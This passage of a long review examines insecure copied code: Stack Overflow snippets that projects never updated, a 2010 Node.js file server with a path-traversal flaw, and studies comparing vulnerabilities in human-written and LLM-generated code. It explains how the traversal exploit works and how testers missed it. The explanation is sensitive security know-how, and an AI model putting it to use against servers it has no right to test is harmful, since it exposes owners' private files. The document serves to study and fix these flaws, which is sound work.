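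Developers who run a snippet to see whether it works test it with ordinary input in their own setup. This usually misses both flaws in the original snippet and assumptions that no longer hold in the new context, because neither shows until somebody supplies input that triggers the problem. The interviews therefore show why insecure code gets through, but they do not support one explanation over the other.

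Developers change some of the code they copy. Bai and colleagues cite an inspection of 289 source files that credit Stack Overflow, which concluded that 31.5% of the developers had modified the code. *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared 400 Stack Overflow examples with their counterparts on GitHub and sorted the differences into 24 types. Some of the changes made the code safer, for example by adding a condition or closing a file the example left open. Changes like these can repair a mismatch, but only if the developer notices that the new program needs them.

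### Copies that never caught up

An answer can also improve after someone has copied it. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues studied how often projects updated their copies to match. They searched 11,479 popular GitHub projects for every version of 1.5 million Java, JavaScript, Python and C snippets that users had edited at least once. They did not require a link to the post, since most developers don't include one.

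Common code matches many posts, so the researchers had to choose the most likely source of each match. They discarded posts that were newer than the copy, then preferred the most similar version, answers over questions, and popular posts over obscure ones. They tested these rules on 315 passages whose developers had named the source, with the source hidden. The rules picked the right post in 304 cases (96.5%). The test covers only developers who give credit, and some of the other matches may have come from a tutorial that both the developer and the poster had copied.

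The search found reused snippets in 2,824 projects. Of the 4,755 snippet versions in use, 2,405 (51%) were no longer the current version on Stack Overflow, and 2,109 projects contained at least one of these. Jallow and colleagues checked the projects' histories and found no developer who had updated a copy after the answer changed.

Most of the missed edits were unrelated to security. The researchers searched comments and edit messages for words that suggest a security problem or a bug and checked the results by hand. They confirmed that 43 projects, about 2% of those with outdated copies, lacked corrections made to 26 posts. In 38 of the 43, the missing correction concerned a recognised type of security weakness, and in the other five it concerned an ordinary bug. The true number is probably higher, because a snippet counted as secure unless somebody on Stack Overflow had pointed out the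 problem. Thirteen of the 43 projects had missed the correction even though they linked to the post.

Jallow and colleagues checked whether the copy or the warning came first for 29 copies of snippets that drew a security comment. In 17 cases, the developer copied the code before anyone had posted such a comment, so there was no warning to see. The first one appeared on average almost three years later. In the other 12, the warning had been on the page for an average of 495 days when the developer copied the code. One project added a function with a buffer overflow nine days after a commenter had described the problem.

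The maintainers responded very differently from the owners whom Verdi and colleagues contacted. Jallow and colleagues notified all 43 projects, and 33 fixed the code. Three more replied that nobody maintained the project anymore. These were popular, active projects, which may explain much of the difference. Still, most of these maintainers had apparently not known about the problem, since they would have had little reason to fix a flaw they had already judged harmless in their program.

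### Outdated copies and outdated code

Code can become unsafe without moving or changing. Programs often turn a password into an encryption key by repeating a calculation many times, which slows down anyone trying to guess the password. A widely used standard from 2000 recommended at least 1,000 repetitions, and Bai and colleagues treated anything below that as insecure. Computers are now so much faster that 1,000 repetitions, acceptable in 2000, are far too few. This weakness affects the original post as much as any copy, so the cause is outdated code rather than context mismatch.

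Jallow and colleagues count a copy as outdated if Stack Overflow has a newer version, whatever the reason for the edit, so their 51% figure does not support this explanation. The largest groups of missed security corrections concerned files or other resources left open, missing checks for unusual conditions, and incorrect conversions between data types. These faults were in the code from the start, but nobody noticed them for years.

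The distinction can be hard to draw, as in one of the worst cases, a 2009 answer that explains how to format XML, a common text format for data, in Java. An XML document can contain an instruction to load another file. The code did not block such instructions, so a malicious document could make a program disclose confidential files. Developers of the Apache search engine Lucene-Solr added the code in January 2012. A commenter described the problem almost ten years after the last change to the answer, and the correction followed in March 2021.

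The copy was out of date by then, but the attack was already known when the answer appeared, so no later discovery had made the code unsafe. The code would be safe from it in a program that formats only XML it has produced itself, because that program would never receive a malicious document. Context mismatch is the best description if the person who wrote the answer had that use in mind, but the code doesn't show whether they did.

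A reused function that strips spaces from the ends of a text has a similar hidden condition. It passes each character to a C library function that may misbehave on characters outside the basic English set, so the fault never appears in a program that handles only plain English text. A commenter pointed out the fault eight years after the post appeared, and the post was corrected 20 days later. Four projects still had the old version.

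There is less evidence for outdated code in the strict sense, and the studies give few examples of code that was secure when somebody copied it and became insecure later. Jallow and colleagues list 26 projects that had missed improvements such as the use of newer Java features, but those edits did not fix security problems. The studies do show that copies don't receive corrections, so any flaw lasts longer.

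### Newer versions that a project may not need

An improvement to an answer may not suit every project that copied the older version. Wiratsin, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study of Java code improvements*, tested this by offering the improvements to the projects. They compared code in 10,673 Java projects with all versions of 140,840 edited answers and found 793 passages that resembled an older version. Two reviewers checked whether each newer version did the same job with compatible libraries and could go into the project without changing its intended behaviour.

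They judged 391 of the 793 newer versions applicable and 402 not, so an edit that improves an answer may be useless to a project that already contains the code. But the 402 include trivial edits, such as added comments, so not all of them are safeguards that a project could do without. Of the 391 applicable edits, 57 fixed bugs and only two concerned security or cryptography.

Wiratsin and colleagues then submitted 80 of the changes to the projects' maintainers, who accepted 19 (23.75%). Of the 57 requests that carried the changes, 37 were still waiting for a review, so the low rate doesn't show that the maintainers thought the rest unnecessary. Maintainers closed five requests without adopting the change, two with a request to follow the project's procedure and three without comment.

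The most successful request is the closest to evidence that a safeguard can be redundant. It proposed that Bouncy Castle, an encryption library, add checks to a function that compares two lists of bytes and crashes if one is missing. The owner agreed there was a problem, but deleted the function and used one already in the library. Eight of the 19 acceptances were changes like this in Bouncy Castle. The first was in test code, where a crash would have inconvenienced developers but not endangered users.

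The newest version of an answer isn't always the safest. Wiratsin and colleagues cite an analysis of 94,994 edited Python answers, which found that edits introduced new vulnerabilities in 20.5% of cases. A tool that updated every copy to the latest version would add some vulnerabilities along with the corrections.

### What older figures are worth

Stack Overflow answers keep changing, so the percentage of insecure snippets on the site depends on when it is measured. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier studies on newer data and found that the results of four changed substantially. In the table, the newer data are from June 2022. The original data are from 2018, except for the Dicos tool, which its developers tested on data from 2020.

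| Subject of the original study | Measure | Original result | Newer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ snippets | Snippets with a weakness | 11,748 | 30,254 |
| Dicos, a tool that detects insecure posts | Share of its warnings that were correct | 91% | 11% |
| Python answers | Questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| JavaScript snippets | Violations of coding rules, mostly of style | 5.6 million | 7.4 million |

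Some of this is due to changes in method rather than changes on Stack Overflow. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the C and C++ study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, they used a newer version of the program that scans for weaknesses. They also had to omit a step that filtered snippets by language, because the old software was no longer available. The number of snippets long enough to scan grew by only 30%, while the number with a weakness more than doubled and one type of weakness rose from 482 cases to 10,911. A better scanner probably accounts for much of that increase.

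The Dicos result has a similar problem. Hong and colleagues, who built the tool, had reported 12,458 insecure posts. When Jallow and Bugiel ran the published program, it flagged 26,550 posts on the same data and 30,359 on the newer data, so most of the increase did not come from the newer data. The drop from 91% to 11% still shows that the tool's warnings need checking, but it doesn't measure how much the site itself had changed.

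The Python comparison is the most reliable, because Jallow and Bugiel first reproduced Rahman and colleagues' original numbers on the old data. Insecure connections and weak ciphers became rarer, but the number of snippets open to code injection rose from 2,319 to 5,734.

The two studies whose results held up were both by Fischer and colleagues, including the one that traced snippets into Android apps. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that encryption mistakes are a niche subject and that it takes an expert to notice and correct them. If so, the finding that many encryption snippets on the site are insecure still holds because few people could fix them.

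The C++ study by Verdi and colleagues uses data up to September 2018, and Jallow and Bugiel did not repeat it. Users may since have corrected some of the 69 answers, so the study may not reflect what developers find on the site today. It may still be accurate for code that developers copied before 2018, because Jallow and colleagues found no project that had updated its copy when the answer changed.

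## A Node.js file server: from a 2010 post to chatbot answers

Jallow and colleagues found projects that had missed a correction to the original post. The earliest known copy of one popular Node.js file server, posted in 2010, was itself still vulnerable in 2025, although a reader had pointed out the flaw in 2012. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) traces the code from that post to Stack Overflow, programming courses, more than a thousand GitHub projects and chatbot answers. No other human-written snippet has such a well-documented route into model output, although the last step, into chatbot answers, is the least certain.

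### How the server leaves its folder

The code runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. It is a static file server, a program that sends the files in one folder to anyone who requests them. If someone requests `/logo.png`, the server should send `logo.png` from that folder.

The program uses the standard function `path.join` to add the path from the requested address to the folder's location, then reads whatever is at the resulting location. But the path can contain `..`, which means "go up to the parent folder". For each `..`, `path.join` removes one folder from the location, so a request with enough of them leads outside the folder. The server then sends a file that its owner never meant to publish, such as the computer's list of user accounts or the settings in which many programs keep passwords. This flaw is known as path traversal, or CWE-22. Many versions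 also load the whole file into memory before sending it, so a request for an endless system file can crash the server.

The fix is to check where the path ends up. MDN, Mozilla's documentation site for web developers, had a vulnerable copy from 2015 and corrected it in 2022. The server in MDN's *Node.js server without a framework* still joins the two parts, but then tests whether the result begins with the location of the public folder, "static", and returns a "not found" page if it doesn't. The check is reliable only if no neighbouring folder has a name that also begins with "static", since it would accept a path into one called "static-old".

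For other people's projects, Akhoundali and colleagues chose a cruder fix that rejects any address with two dots in a row, the usual way to refer to a parent folder. They chose it partly because it is hard to tell which folder a project is meant to publish without knowing the whole project.

### Fifteen years of warnings

The oldest copy they found is ryanflorence's *Node.JS static file web server*, posted in 2010 on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing short pieces of code. Its description reads "Put it in your path to fire up servers in any directory". The post has 543 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and 204 users have made their own copies.

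Another developer repeated the 2012 warning in 2014, and someone replied that they had tested the code and it was safe. In June 2018 a commenter wrote "This is insecure" and explained how a stranger could read any file. Someone replied in 2020, "I guess you're not familiar with how path.join works", believing that the function could not produce a path outside the folder. Akhoundali eventually demonstrated in the same thread that it can.

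Far more of the comments are about a function that a newer version of Node.js had renamed. The script still started normally but failed when the first request arrived, and at least half a dozen people pointed this out. In 2016 one of them wrote "Fixed the whole code" and posted a version that worked again but still had the path traversal flaw. Anyone who ran the old script on a newer Node.js and opened a page would notice the failure, but ordinary use did not reveal the security flaw.

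The code appeared in a Stack Overflow answer in late 2015, and users edited the answer several times without removing the flaw. In 2016 the code appeared under another question, where a developer suspected the problem but couldn't confirm it, and readers continued to treat the code as safe. That page has had more than 88,000 views. Several Node.js courses taught the same pattern, and Leiden University's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* reports that it also appeared in YouTube tutorials and at well-known software companies.

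Akhoundali and colleagues think the flaw survived mainly because of how people tested for it. A browser resolves parent-folder marks (`../`) before it sends a request, so the server receives an ordinary address inside the folder. The server usually replies that there is no such file, which looks like proof that the code is safe. The command-line tool cURL also resolves these marks unless the user turns this off. Attackers can use a program that sends the address unchanged.

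The server assumes that the client has already cleaned up the address, which was true in every browser test. Akhoundali and colleagues inferred this explanation from the comment threads and did not ask the developers. The explanation fits the person who tested the code in 2014. The person who replied in 2020 made a different mistake. They were wrong about what `path.join` does, and a browser test would have seemed to confirm their belief.

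### Was it safe on the author's own computer?

There is a serious case for context mismatch. The description suggests that the script was meant for convenience on the author's own machine, and when it starts it prints an address at `localhost`, a computer's name for itself. If only the owner can send requests, a server that returns any file does no harm, because the owner can open those files anyway. Three maintainers who declined a fix from Akhoundali and colleagues said their server was only for development or testing.

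Others have made the same distinction for similar programs. Vulners' *Directory Traversal* (2017), a security notice for a small file server with the same flaw, recommends using the server only for local development. GitLab's *Relative Path Traversal*, a notice about another such server, describes the risk as significantly lower if the server runs under an account that can open very few files.

However, the 2010 script does not restrict access to the computer's owner. It specifies a port but not a network connection, so Node.js accepts requests from every network the computer is on. Unless a firewall blocks them, other people on the same café or conference Wi-Fi can reach the server while the developer is working. Akhoundali and colleagues similarly note that a vulnerable server used in automated testing exposes the machine running the tests until they finish.

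The file server is also harder to defend than the empty TrustManager. The data in a test app is usually invented, but a file server on a developer's laptop exposes the laptop's real files, which may include access keys for other systems.

I would therefore call the code flawed at the source, although a firewall or a restriction to `localhost` makes it nearly harmless. Moving it to a public server made the damage much worse, but the program is meant to publish one folder, and it can serve files outside that folder wherever it runs. Adding a check to the original would have helped everyone who copied it later, without inconveniencing local users. A permission check inside `get_record` would have neither advantage, because it could be redundant behind the administrator's menu and would need the user's identity. The flaw is even clearer in the courses and Stack Overflow answers, which presented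 the code as a way to build a web server and did not carry over the author's habit of running it only at home.

### Finding the vulnerable projects on GitHub

Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files containing five terms that such a server needs, including the command that starts a web server and the name of Node's file module. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so their program repeatedly split the search into smaller ones by adding words from the files it had already found. The researchers then used a static analysis tool to pick out the suspicious files and tried to start each one in a sandbox.

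The last step was an exploit test, in which they ran a known attack to see whether it worked. They put a file of random text outside the folder that the server was supposed to publish, and counted the server as vulnerable only if it returned that text.

| Stage | Files |
|---|---|
| Contained all the search terms | 41,870 |
| Looked vulnerable to the static analysis tool | 8,397 |
| Started in the sandbox | 4,489 |
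| Gave up the hidden file | 1,756 |
| Also crashed when asked for an endless file | 484 |

Of the files that looked vulnerable and would start, 61% did not expose the hidden file when tested. Static analysis alone would have made the problem look much larger. But the test also missed some real cases. The researchers manually started 30 popular projects that their program had failed to run, and nine were vulnerable. They also excluded copies of whole projects, and the most popular project in their data had more than 5,200 copies.

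The paper reports 1,756 vulnerable projects, but that figure seems to count files. Since 36 projects had two vulnerable files each, the number of projects is probably closer to 1,720.

The severity scores are less certain. The researchers automatically scored each case using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The scores ranged from 6.1 to 9.1, with a median of 9.1, which counts as critical. But under the rules they describe, a server that strangers can reach over a network gets 9.1 only if the crash attack works as well. Otherwise, the standard formula gives 7.5. Only 484 of the 1,756 crashed, so the median should be no higher than 7.5, and either the published median or the crash count is probably wrong.

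A score also doesn't measure whether anyone runs the program where strangers can reach it. The sandbox gave every project a network and an attacker, including projects that only ever run on their owner's computer. The exploit test therefore shows that the code has the flaw, but not how many of these servers are exposed.

### What the maintainers did

The researchers sent full details and a fix to 464 projects, and 63 of them (14%) removed the flaw. They contacted 31 very popular projects privately, and 13 of those (42%) fixed it. The other 433 received a public proposal to change the code. Maintainers accepted 46 of these proposals and wrote their own fix in four more cases.

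GPT-4 wrote the proposed fixes and produced working ones for 1,600 of the vulnerable files, usually by adding five lines. These fixes existed only in the researchers' own copies, although Leiden University's article reports that around 1,600 projects "have already been patched". Sixty-three public projects were known to be fixed.

Jallow and colleagues had much more success, but with popular, active projects, whereas Akhoundali and colleagues included projects with as few as six stars. Akhoundali and colleagues also sent hundreds of similar messages from one account, and two maintainers thought the messages were spam. Maintainers turned down only 24 of the 433 proposals, either refusing outright or using their own fix instead, and only three of those 24 maintainers said that the server was for development or testing. Most maintainers didn't respond, so the low success rate is weak evidence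 that owners thought the flaw harmless in their setting. One of the four who wrote their own fix ran a web development course at a leading American university and put the correction into the next version of the course material.

### Asking chatbots for the same server

Akhoundali and colleagues then asked chatbots to write a static file server. They used eight chatbots or chatbot settings and collected ten answers from each for every request. Cyber Security News, in *New Study Uncovers Vulnerable Code Pattern Exposes GitHub Projects To Path Traversal*, lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot, Claude and Gemini. The researchers tested Copilot in its balanced, creative and precise modes.

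In one version of the test, the first message did not mention security, and a follow-up message asked the chatbot to make its code secure. In the other, the first message asked for a secure server. Both versions ruled out third-party libraries. The researchers ran the attack against every answer.

| Request | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| A static file server | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Follow-up: make it secure | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |
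| A secure static file server, asked for at once | 56 of 80 (70%) |

GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode never produced a secure answer, so they account for 20 of the vulnerable answers in each row. Among the other six chatbots, 93% of answers were vulnerable when security was not mentioned, 37% after the follow-up, and 60% when the first message asked for a secure server. Only Copilot's creative mode did better when the first message asked for security than after a follow-up. The follow-up may work better because the chatbot then has finished code to examine, but the experiment did not test this. Ten answers per chatbot are also too few to rank the chatbots.

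The first row fits the explanation that models leave out a safeguard nobody requested. The third row doesn't fit it well, since most answers were still vulnerable when the request explicitly asked for security. The models either did not connect "secure" with this flaw or wrongly treated their code as safe, as the commenters on the Gist had done. Context mismatch explains little here because the chatbot wrote the complete program, so no other code could have confined the path.

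### Similar code and copied code

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots "have learned the vulnerable code pattern" and describe them as contaminated or poisoned by it. This is plausible because the pattern was common on GitHub and Stack Overflow, and public code from such sites is a large part of models' training data. But the experiment recorded only whether the attack succeeded. The researchers did not compare the answers with the Gist or any other source, and they had no access to the training data.

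The answers could also be vulnerable because joining the folder and the requested path is the obvious way to write this program, and somebody who has never seen the Gist could easily do it and forget the check. Programmers have made the same mistake in code that looks different. In bitdivine (2020), *Dangerous example*, a user warned a project that its sample server was open to path traversal and that people would probably copy it. That server attached the requested address to the folder's name without using `path.join`. The maintainer agreed, replying, "I don't want people to put that code in production". A textbook recipe, Packt's *Securing against filesystem hacking exploits*, has readers write a deliberately insecure Node.js file server to learn about such mistakes, which suggests that they were already familiar.

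The ban on third-party libraries may also have raised the share of vulnerable answers. Popular web frameworks for Node.js include a tested file server that confines requests to its folder, and a developer who asks without this restriction may well get an answer that uses one of these frameworks. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two coding agents build the same web application and ran 33 exploit tests against each version. They found that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework used. The ban made sense for studying this pattern, but the 95% figure does not estimate how often chatbot users end up with a vulnerable file server.

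Shared incidental details would be better evidence of copying than a shared flaw, and the 2010 script has several. A missing comma makes the port number a global variable, as a commenter noticed in 2016. The script also calls the function that Node.js later renamed, and it prints a particular message about how to shut the server down. None of these details helps to serve files, so two programmers would be unlikely to produce all of them independently. A chatbot answer that contained them would almost certainly derive from this script or one of its copies. An answer that shares only the missing check could come from the script, from thousands of similar programs or from the way the task is usually described.

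Researchers could go further by training one small model on public code that includes the vulnerable pattern and another on the same code with the pattern corrected, then giving both the same request. If the second model wrote safe servers, the vulnerable examples would be the cause of the flaw. If it also left out the check, the task itself would be enough to produce the flaw.

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the GitHub projects. The search terms are names that appear in almost any hand-written Node.js file server, and the exploit test detects a behaviour regardless of who wrote the code. The number of vulnerable files grew until 2017, soon after the code had appeared on Stack Overflow and MDN, and again from 2019, when a popular free course came out. Akhoundali and colleagues treat the link to the course as a hypothesis and note that the number of developers and projects was rising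 anyway. The 1,756 cases are a reliable count of vulnerable servers, but not all of them necessarily derive from one post.

### Models of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the chatbot test with models from 2026. The original models are now several generations old, so the 95% and 70% figures should not be applied to current models.

Path traversal still occurs in generated code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that insufficient sanitization of outside input caused 79% of the path traversal cases in its sample. Some programs didn't check the input at all, and others checked only that the file name had the expected ending, which doesn't confine the path to the intended directory. The 79% is a share of the vulnerable cases, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake.

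The closest recent parallel is a task in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026). It comes from LocalAI, an application for running AI models. LocalAI can install a model from an address supplied by a user, and if that address refers to a file on the server's own disk, the server must check whether the user is allowed to access it. Six models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were asked to write the function that fetches from the address. All six functions took the file's location from the address, followed any links to the real file and read it without checking that it was in a permitted folder. GPT-5.6-Sol's version worked as requested but failed all 11 hidden security tests.

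Models from different companies wrote nearly the same unsafe code for this task, which is not a copy of the Gist. They may have learned it from similar public programs, or the task itself may lead models to write it that way. This is one task from the group that the models secured least often, so it does not show how they would do on the 2010 server.

The chatbots that wrote a whole file server chose the public folder themselves and had everything they needed to restrict requests to it. The benchmark, by contrast, describes the choice of readable files in LocalAI as "a deployment policy" that is not visible from inside the function. A model that wrote only this function could have refused all local files, which might have broken a legitimate use, or it could have looked for the permitted folder elsewhere in the project.

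## The same questions answered by people and by language models

Akhoundali and colleagues found the same flaw in file servers written by people and in chatbot answers, but they did not give people and chatbots the same request. Other studies have collected human and model responses to the same question or function description and scanned both for weaknesses. The mistakes in the two sets are not similar enough to support the claim that models inherited them from human code, including code that had been safe in its original context. Even closer similarity would be only weak evidence for that claim.

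### Java security questions put to ChatGPT

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, took Stack Overflow answers to security-related Java questions, posted between 2008 and 2017. They sent the text of each question to gpt-3.5-turbo, a standard ChatGPT model at the time, and asked for a snippet that compiles. They scanned both sets of code with CodeQL, a static analysis tool that needed compilable Java. This requirement cut the sample from 3,739 code blocks to 216, and to 108 pairs once ChatGPT's code also had to compile.

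| | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one finding | 87 | 83 |
| Findings in total | 248 | 302 |
| Types of weakness (CWE entries) | 19 | 22 |

ChatGPT's code had 18% fewer findings than the Stack Overflow code. (The paper reports 20%, apparently because it divides the difference by the average of the two counts.) The difference in totals was statistically significant, but a pair-by-pair comparison found no significant difference. The pair-by-pair test is safer to rely on because many findings can come from one snippet, and a single Stack Overflow snippet had 24. The paper's conclusion that ChatGPT produced more vulnerabilities, and more types of them, contradicts its own tables, and its advice to developers attributes each source's weaknesses to the other.

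Of the 25 types found, 16 appeared in both ChatGPT's code and Stack Overflow's, three only in ChatGPT's and six only in Stack Overflow's. The table shows the most common shared types, one that matters for the Android case, and every type that appeared in only one source.

| Weakness | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or weak cryptography (CWE-327, 328) | 95 | 122 |
| Files or connections left open (CWE-404, 772) | 37 | 29 |
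| Passwords or keys written into the code (CWE-798) | 36 | 20 |
| Certificates not properly checked (CWE-295) | 13 | 12 |
| Infinite loop (CWE-835) | 8 | 0 |
| System command started in an unsafe way (CWE-78, 88) | 2 | 0 |
| Random number generator created for a single use (CWE-335) | 0 | 16 |
| Comparison that always gives the same result (CWE-570, 571) | 0 | 4 |
| Predictable random numbers (CWE-330, 338) | 0 | 3 |
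| Incomplete rule for when two objects are equal (CWE-581) | 0 | 2 |

Some rows have two numbers because CodeQL seems to attach two CWE labels to the same finding. Counting each such pair once leaves 13 shared types, two that only ChatGPT produced and four that only people produced. Most of the types that only one side produced appear in just a few cases, and some, such as a comparison that always gives the same result, are hardly security problems. The clearest difference is the 16 random number generators.

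The two lists of weakness types are therefore similar, but the two answers to the same question often had different weaknesses. Counting each weakness once per snippet, only 25% appeared in both answers of a pair. The overlap rises to 79% if one counts only whether both snippets had any finding. But about four in five snippets on each side had one, so both would have been flagged by chance in about 67 of the 108 pairs. The actual number works out to about 75.

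If ChatGPT had been repeating the posted answers, far more than a quarter of the weaknesses should have matched. Its training data very probably included many of these posts, since they were years old and public. It may have learned general patterns from them and from other Java code. But two programmers who had never read each other's work would also share many weaknesses if they used the same Java libraries.

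A question can also lead people and language models to the same flaw. Certificate problems were almost equally common in their answers, 13 against 12. If somebody asks how to make Java accept a self-signed certificate, the obvious reply is to switch off the check. As with the empty TrustManager, whether that matters depends on where the code is used, and Hamer and colleagues did not examine whether the people asking were working on a test version or a released app.

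The compilation requirement also makes the sample poorly suited to studying context mismatch. It was most likely to exclude the snippets that depend most on a surrounding program, since those often can't compile on their own.

### C questions newer than the models

Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs AI*, ruled out memorised answers by choosing 113 questions about C posted after the models' training data ended. They used the first version of each accepted answer as the human answer. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every question three times, giving 339 programs per model.

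The comparison covers only calls to risky functions in C's standard library, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits in its destination. Lee and colleagues counted a call as misused if their static analysis tools flagged it. The last row below is derived from the other figures.

| | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky calls | 57 | 917 | 811 | 651 |
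| Risky calls per answer | 0.50 | 2.71 | 2.39 | 1.92 |
| Share misused | 54% | 34% | 42% | 44% |
| Misused calls per answer | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The models called risky functions much more often than people did, but misused a smaller share of them. One sentence in the paper states that people were more likely to use these functions, which contradicts both the abstract and the graphs that the sentence describes.

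The human sample contains only 57 calls, so the margin of error for the 54% runs from roughly 41% to 67%, which includes the figures for Claude and Gemini. Only GPT-5's lower rate clearly differs from the human rate by more than chance would explain.

Answer length explains most of the remaining difference. Lee and colleagues asked the models for a complete program that runs, whereas a person on a forum can reply with a few lines. The models' answers were about three times as long, so they had more room for risky calls. Multiplying the calls per line by the share misused gives between 1.0 and 1.2 misused calls per 100 lines for people and for all three models.

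The difference in form may also explain the higher share of misuse among people. Someone who posts five lines containing `strcpy` leaves the reader to allocate a large enough buffer. A model that writes the whole program has to allocate the buffer itself, so a scanner can check its size. The scanner may then flag the call in the fragment but not in the full program, even if the person asking already had a large enough buffer.

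Lee and colleagues also asked GPT to write safer versions. The number of files with a misused `strcpy` fell from 9 to 2, but for `read`, which loads data from a file or connection, it fell only from 13 to 12. They explain that `strcpy` has a safer substitute that a model can swap in, while `read` does not. A simpler explanation may be that one of their tools, Flawfinder, flags `read` however carefully the program uses it. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *LLMVul*, describe Flawfinder as a scanner that looks for calls to functions on a built-in list of risks.

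Choosing new questions stops a model from repeating the posted answer, but similar weaknesses could still come from patterns the model learned in decades of older C code.

### Nearly 800,000 functions in Python, Java and C

The largest comparison used working software instead of forum posts. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions from more than 34,000 public GitHub projects, each with a short description written by its programmer. They gave three models each function's description and first line, which contains its name and inputs, and had each model write the function. They then scanned the original and generated functions with Semgrep, another static analysis tool.

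The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 (for Python and Java) or the small open model gpt-oss-20B (for C). All are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding.

| Language | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
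| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In their summary, Improta and colleagues say that models wrote 1.4 to 6.5 times as many vulnerable functions as people did in Python and Java. That range leaves out Qwen's Python code, which had only 3% more vulnerable functions than the human code.

People and models triggered almost the same number of weakness types in Python (43 to 45) and C (27 to 29), with a wider range in Java (41 to 51). They differed more in how often each type occurred.

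| Findings | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: no check for unusual conditions | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |
| Python: command injection | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | about 7,300 |
| Java: sensitive data written to logs | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| Java: path traversal | 14 | 2,886 | 3,738 | 4 |
| C: buffer overflow | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
| C: race conditions | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |

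(In a race condition, something changes between the moment a program checks it and the moment it uses it.)

The models differed from each other as well as from people. Given the same Java descriptions, DeepSeek's code had 3,738 path traversal findings and Qwen's had four. A gap that large suggests that one model tends to open files in a way that matches a Semgrep rule and the other doesn't. It therefore makes little sense to treat AI-generated code as having a single profile.

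DeepSeek's Java code contains the best candidate for context mismatch in this study. Log entries with sensitive data and leftover debugging code made up 62% of the findings in that code, and Improta and colleagues describe such patterns as appropriate only during development. For example, a detailed error message is useful to the developer but can help an attacker once the program is public. However, there is no evidence of where the model learned these patterns, and it may have learned them from projects that had already released such code.

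In C, human-written code had the most high-severity findings, 13,565 compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss-20B. But the human functions averaged 26 lines, and those of gpt-oss-20B about 15. Roughly adjusted for length, the rates were 1.8 severe findings per 1,000 lines for people, 1.5 for gpt-oss-20B, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Semgrep could not find weaknesses in 16% of Qwen's C outputs because they were empty or too broken to parse.

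Newer models may have narrowed these differences. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of the descriptions, chosen from those on which at least two of the older models had produced the same class of defect or weakness. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of them, against 22.7% of the human versions, but the gap was clear only in Python, where Claude had 26 command injection findings and people had eight. On 62.8% of the tasks, Claude's code contained the class of defect or weakness for which the task had been selected. Because Claude comes from a different company than the older models, this suggests that the task itself is one cause. These rates do not apply to ordinary tasks, because Improta and colleagues deliberately picked difficult ones.

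### Why similar weaknesses have several possible causes

People and models can share weaknesses partly because the models learned from code that people wrote. Direct evidence of this comes from matching the code itself rather than comparing lists of weakness types. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that nearly 28% of the bugs GPT-4o produced were identical to known buggy code. These were bugs in general, not only security flaws, and a short line can match by accident.

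In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, security experts read 20 failed attempts by each of six current models. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code, and Claude Fable 5 copied it word for word, vulnerability included, more than any other model. That code was already vulnerable in its own project, so this is a flaw at the source rather than context mismatch. Kimi-K3 instead left out whatever the task description did not spell out, so its failures count as omitted safeguards. A scanner could give both kinds of failure the same CWE number.

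An older experiment, *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022), gave the code assistant Copilot 153 situations from real C and C++ projects in which a programmer had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot wrote the same vulnerability in 51 cases, the later fix in 39, and something else in the other 63. It repeated the human mistake a third of the time, much less often than if it were just copying, and some of those 51 may be mistakes that the surrounding code makes likely.

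An argument based only on the types of weakness is even less convincing. *Broken by Default* (2026) notes that most C code on the internet doesn't guard against overflow when it calculates how much memory to reserve, and suggests that models have learned to leave out the guard. That is plausible, but somebody who has never read such code could easily leave out the guard too, as with the file server's missing check.

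People and models can also leave out the same safeguards because neither is shown the project the code is for. A forum question seldom explains who will call the code or what another file has already checked, and a one-line description of a function doesn't either. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) offers this kind of explanation for Java code that reads XML files insecurely, since the safe settings may be in a different file that the model isn't given.

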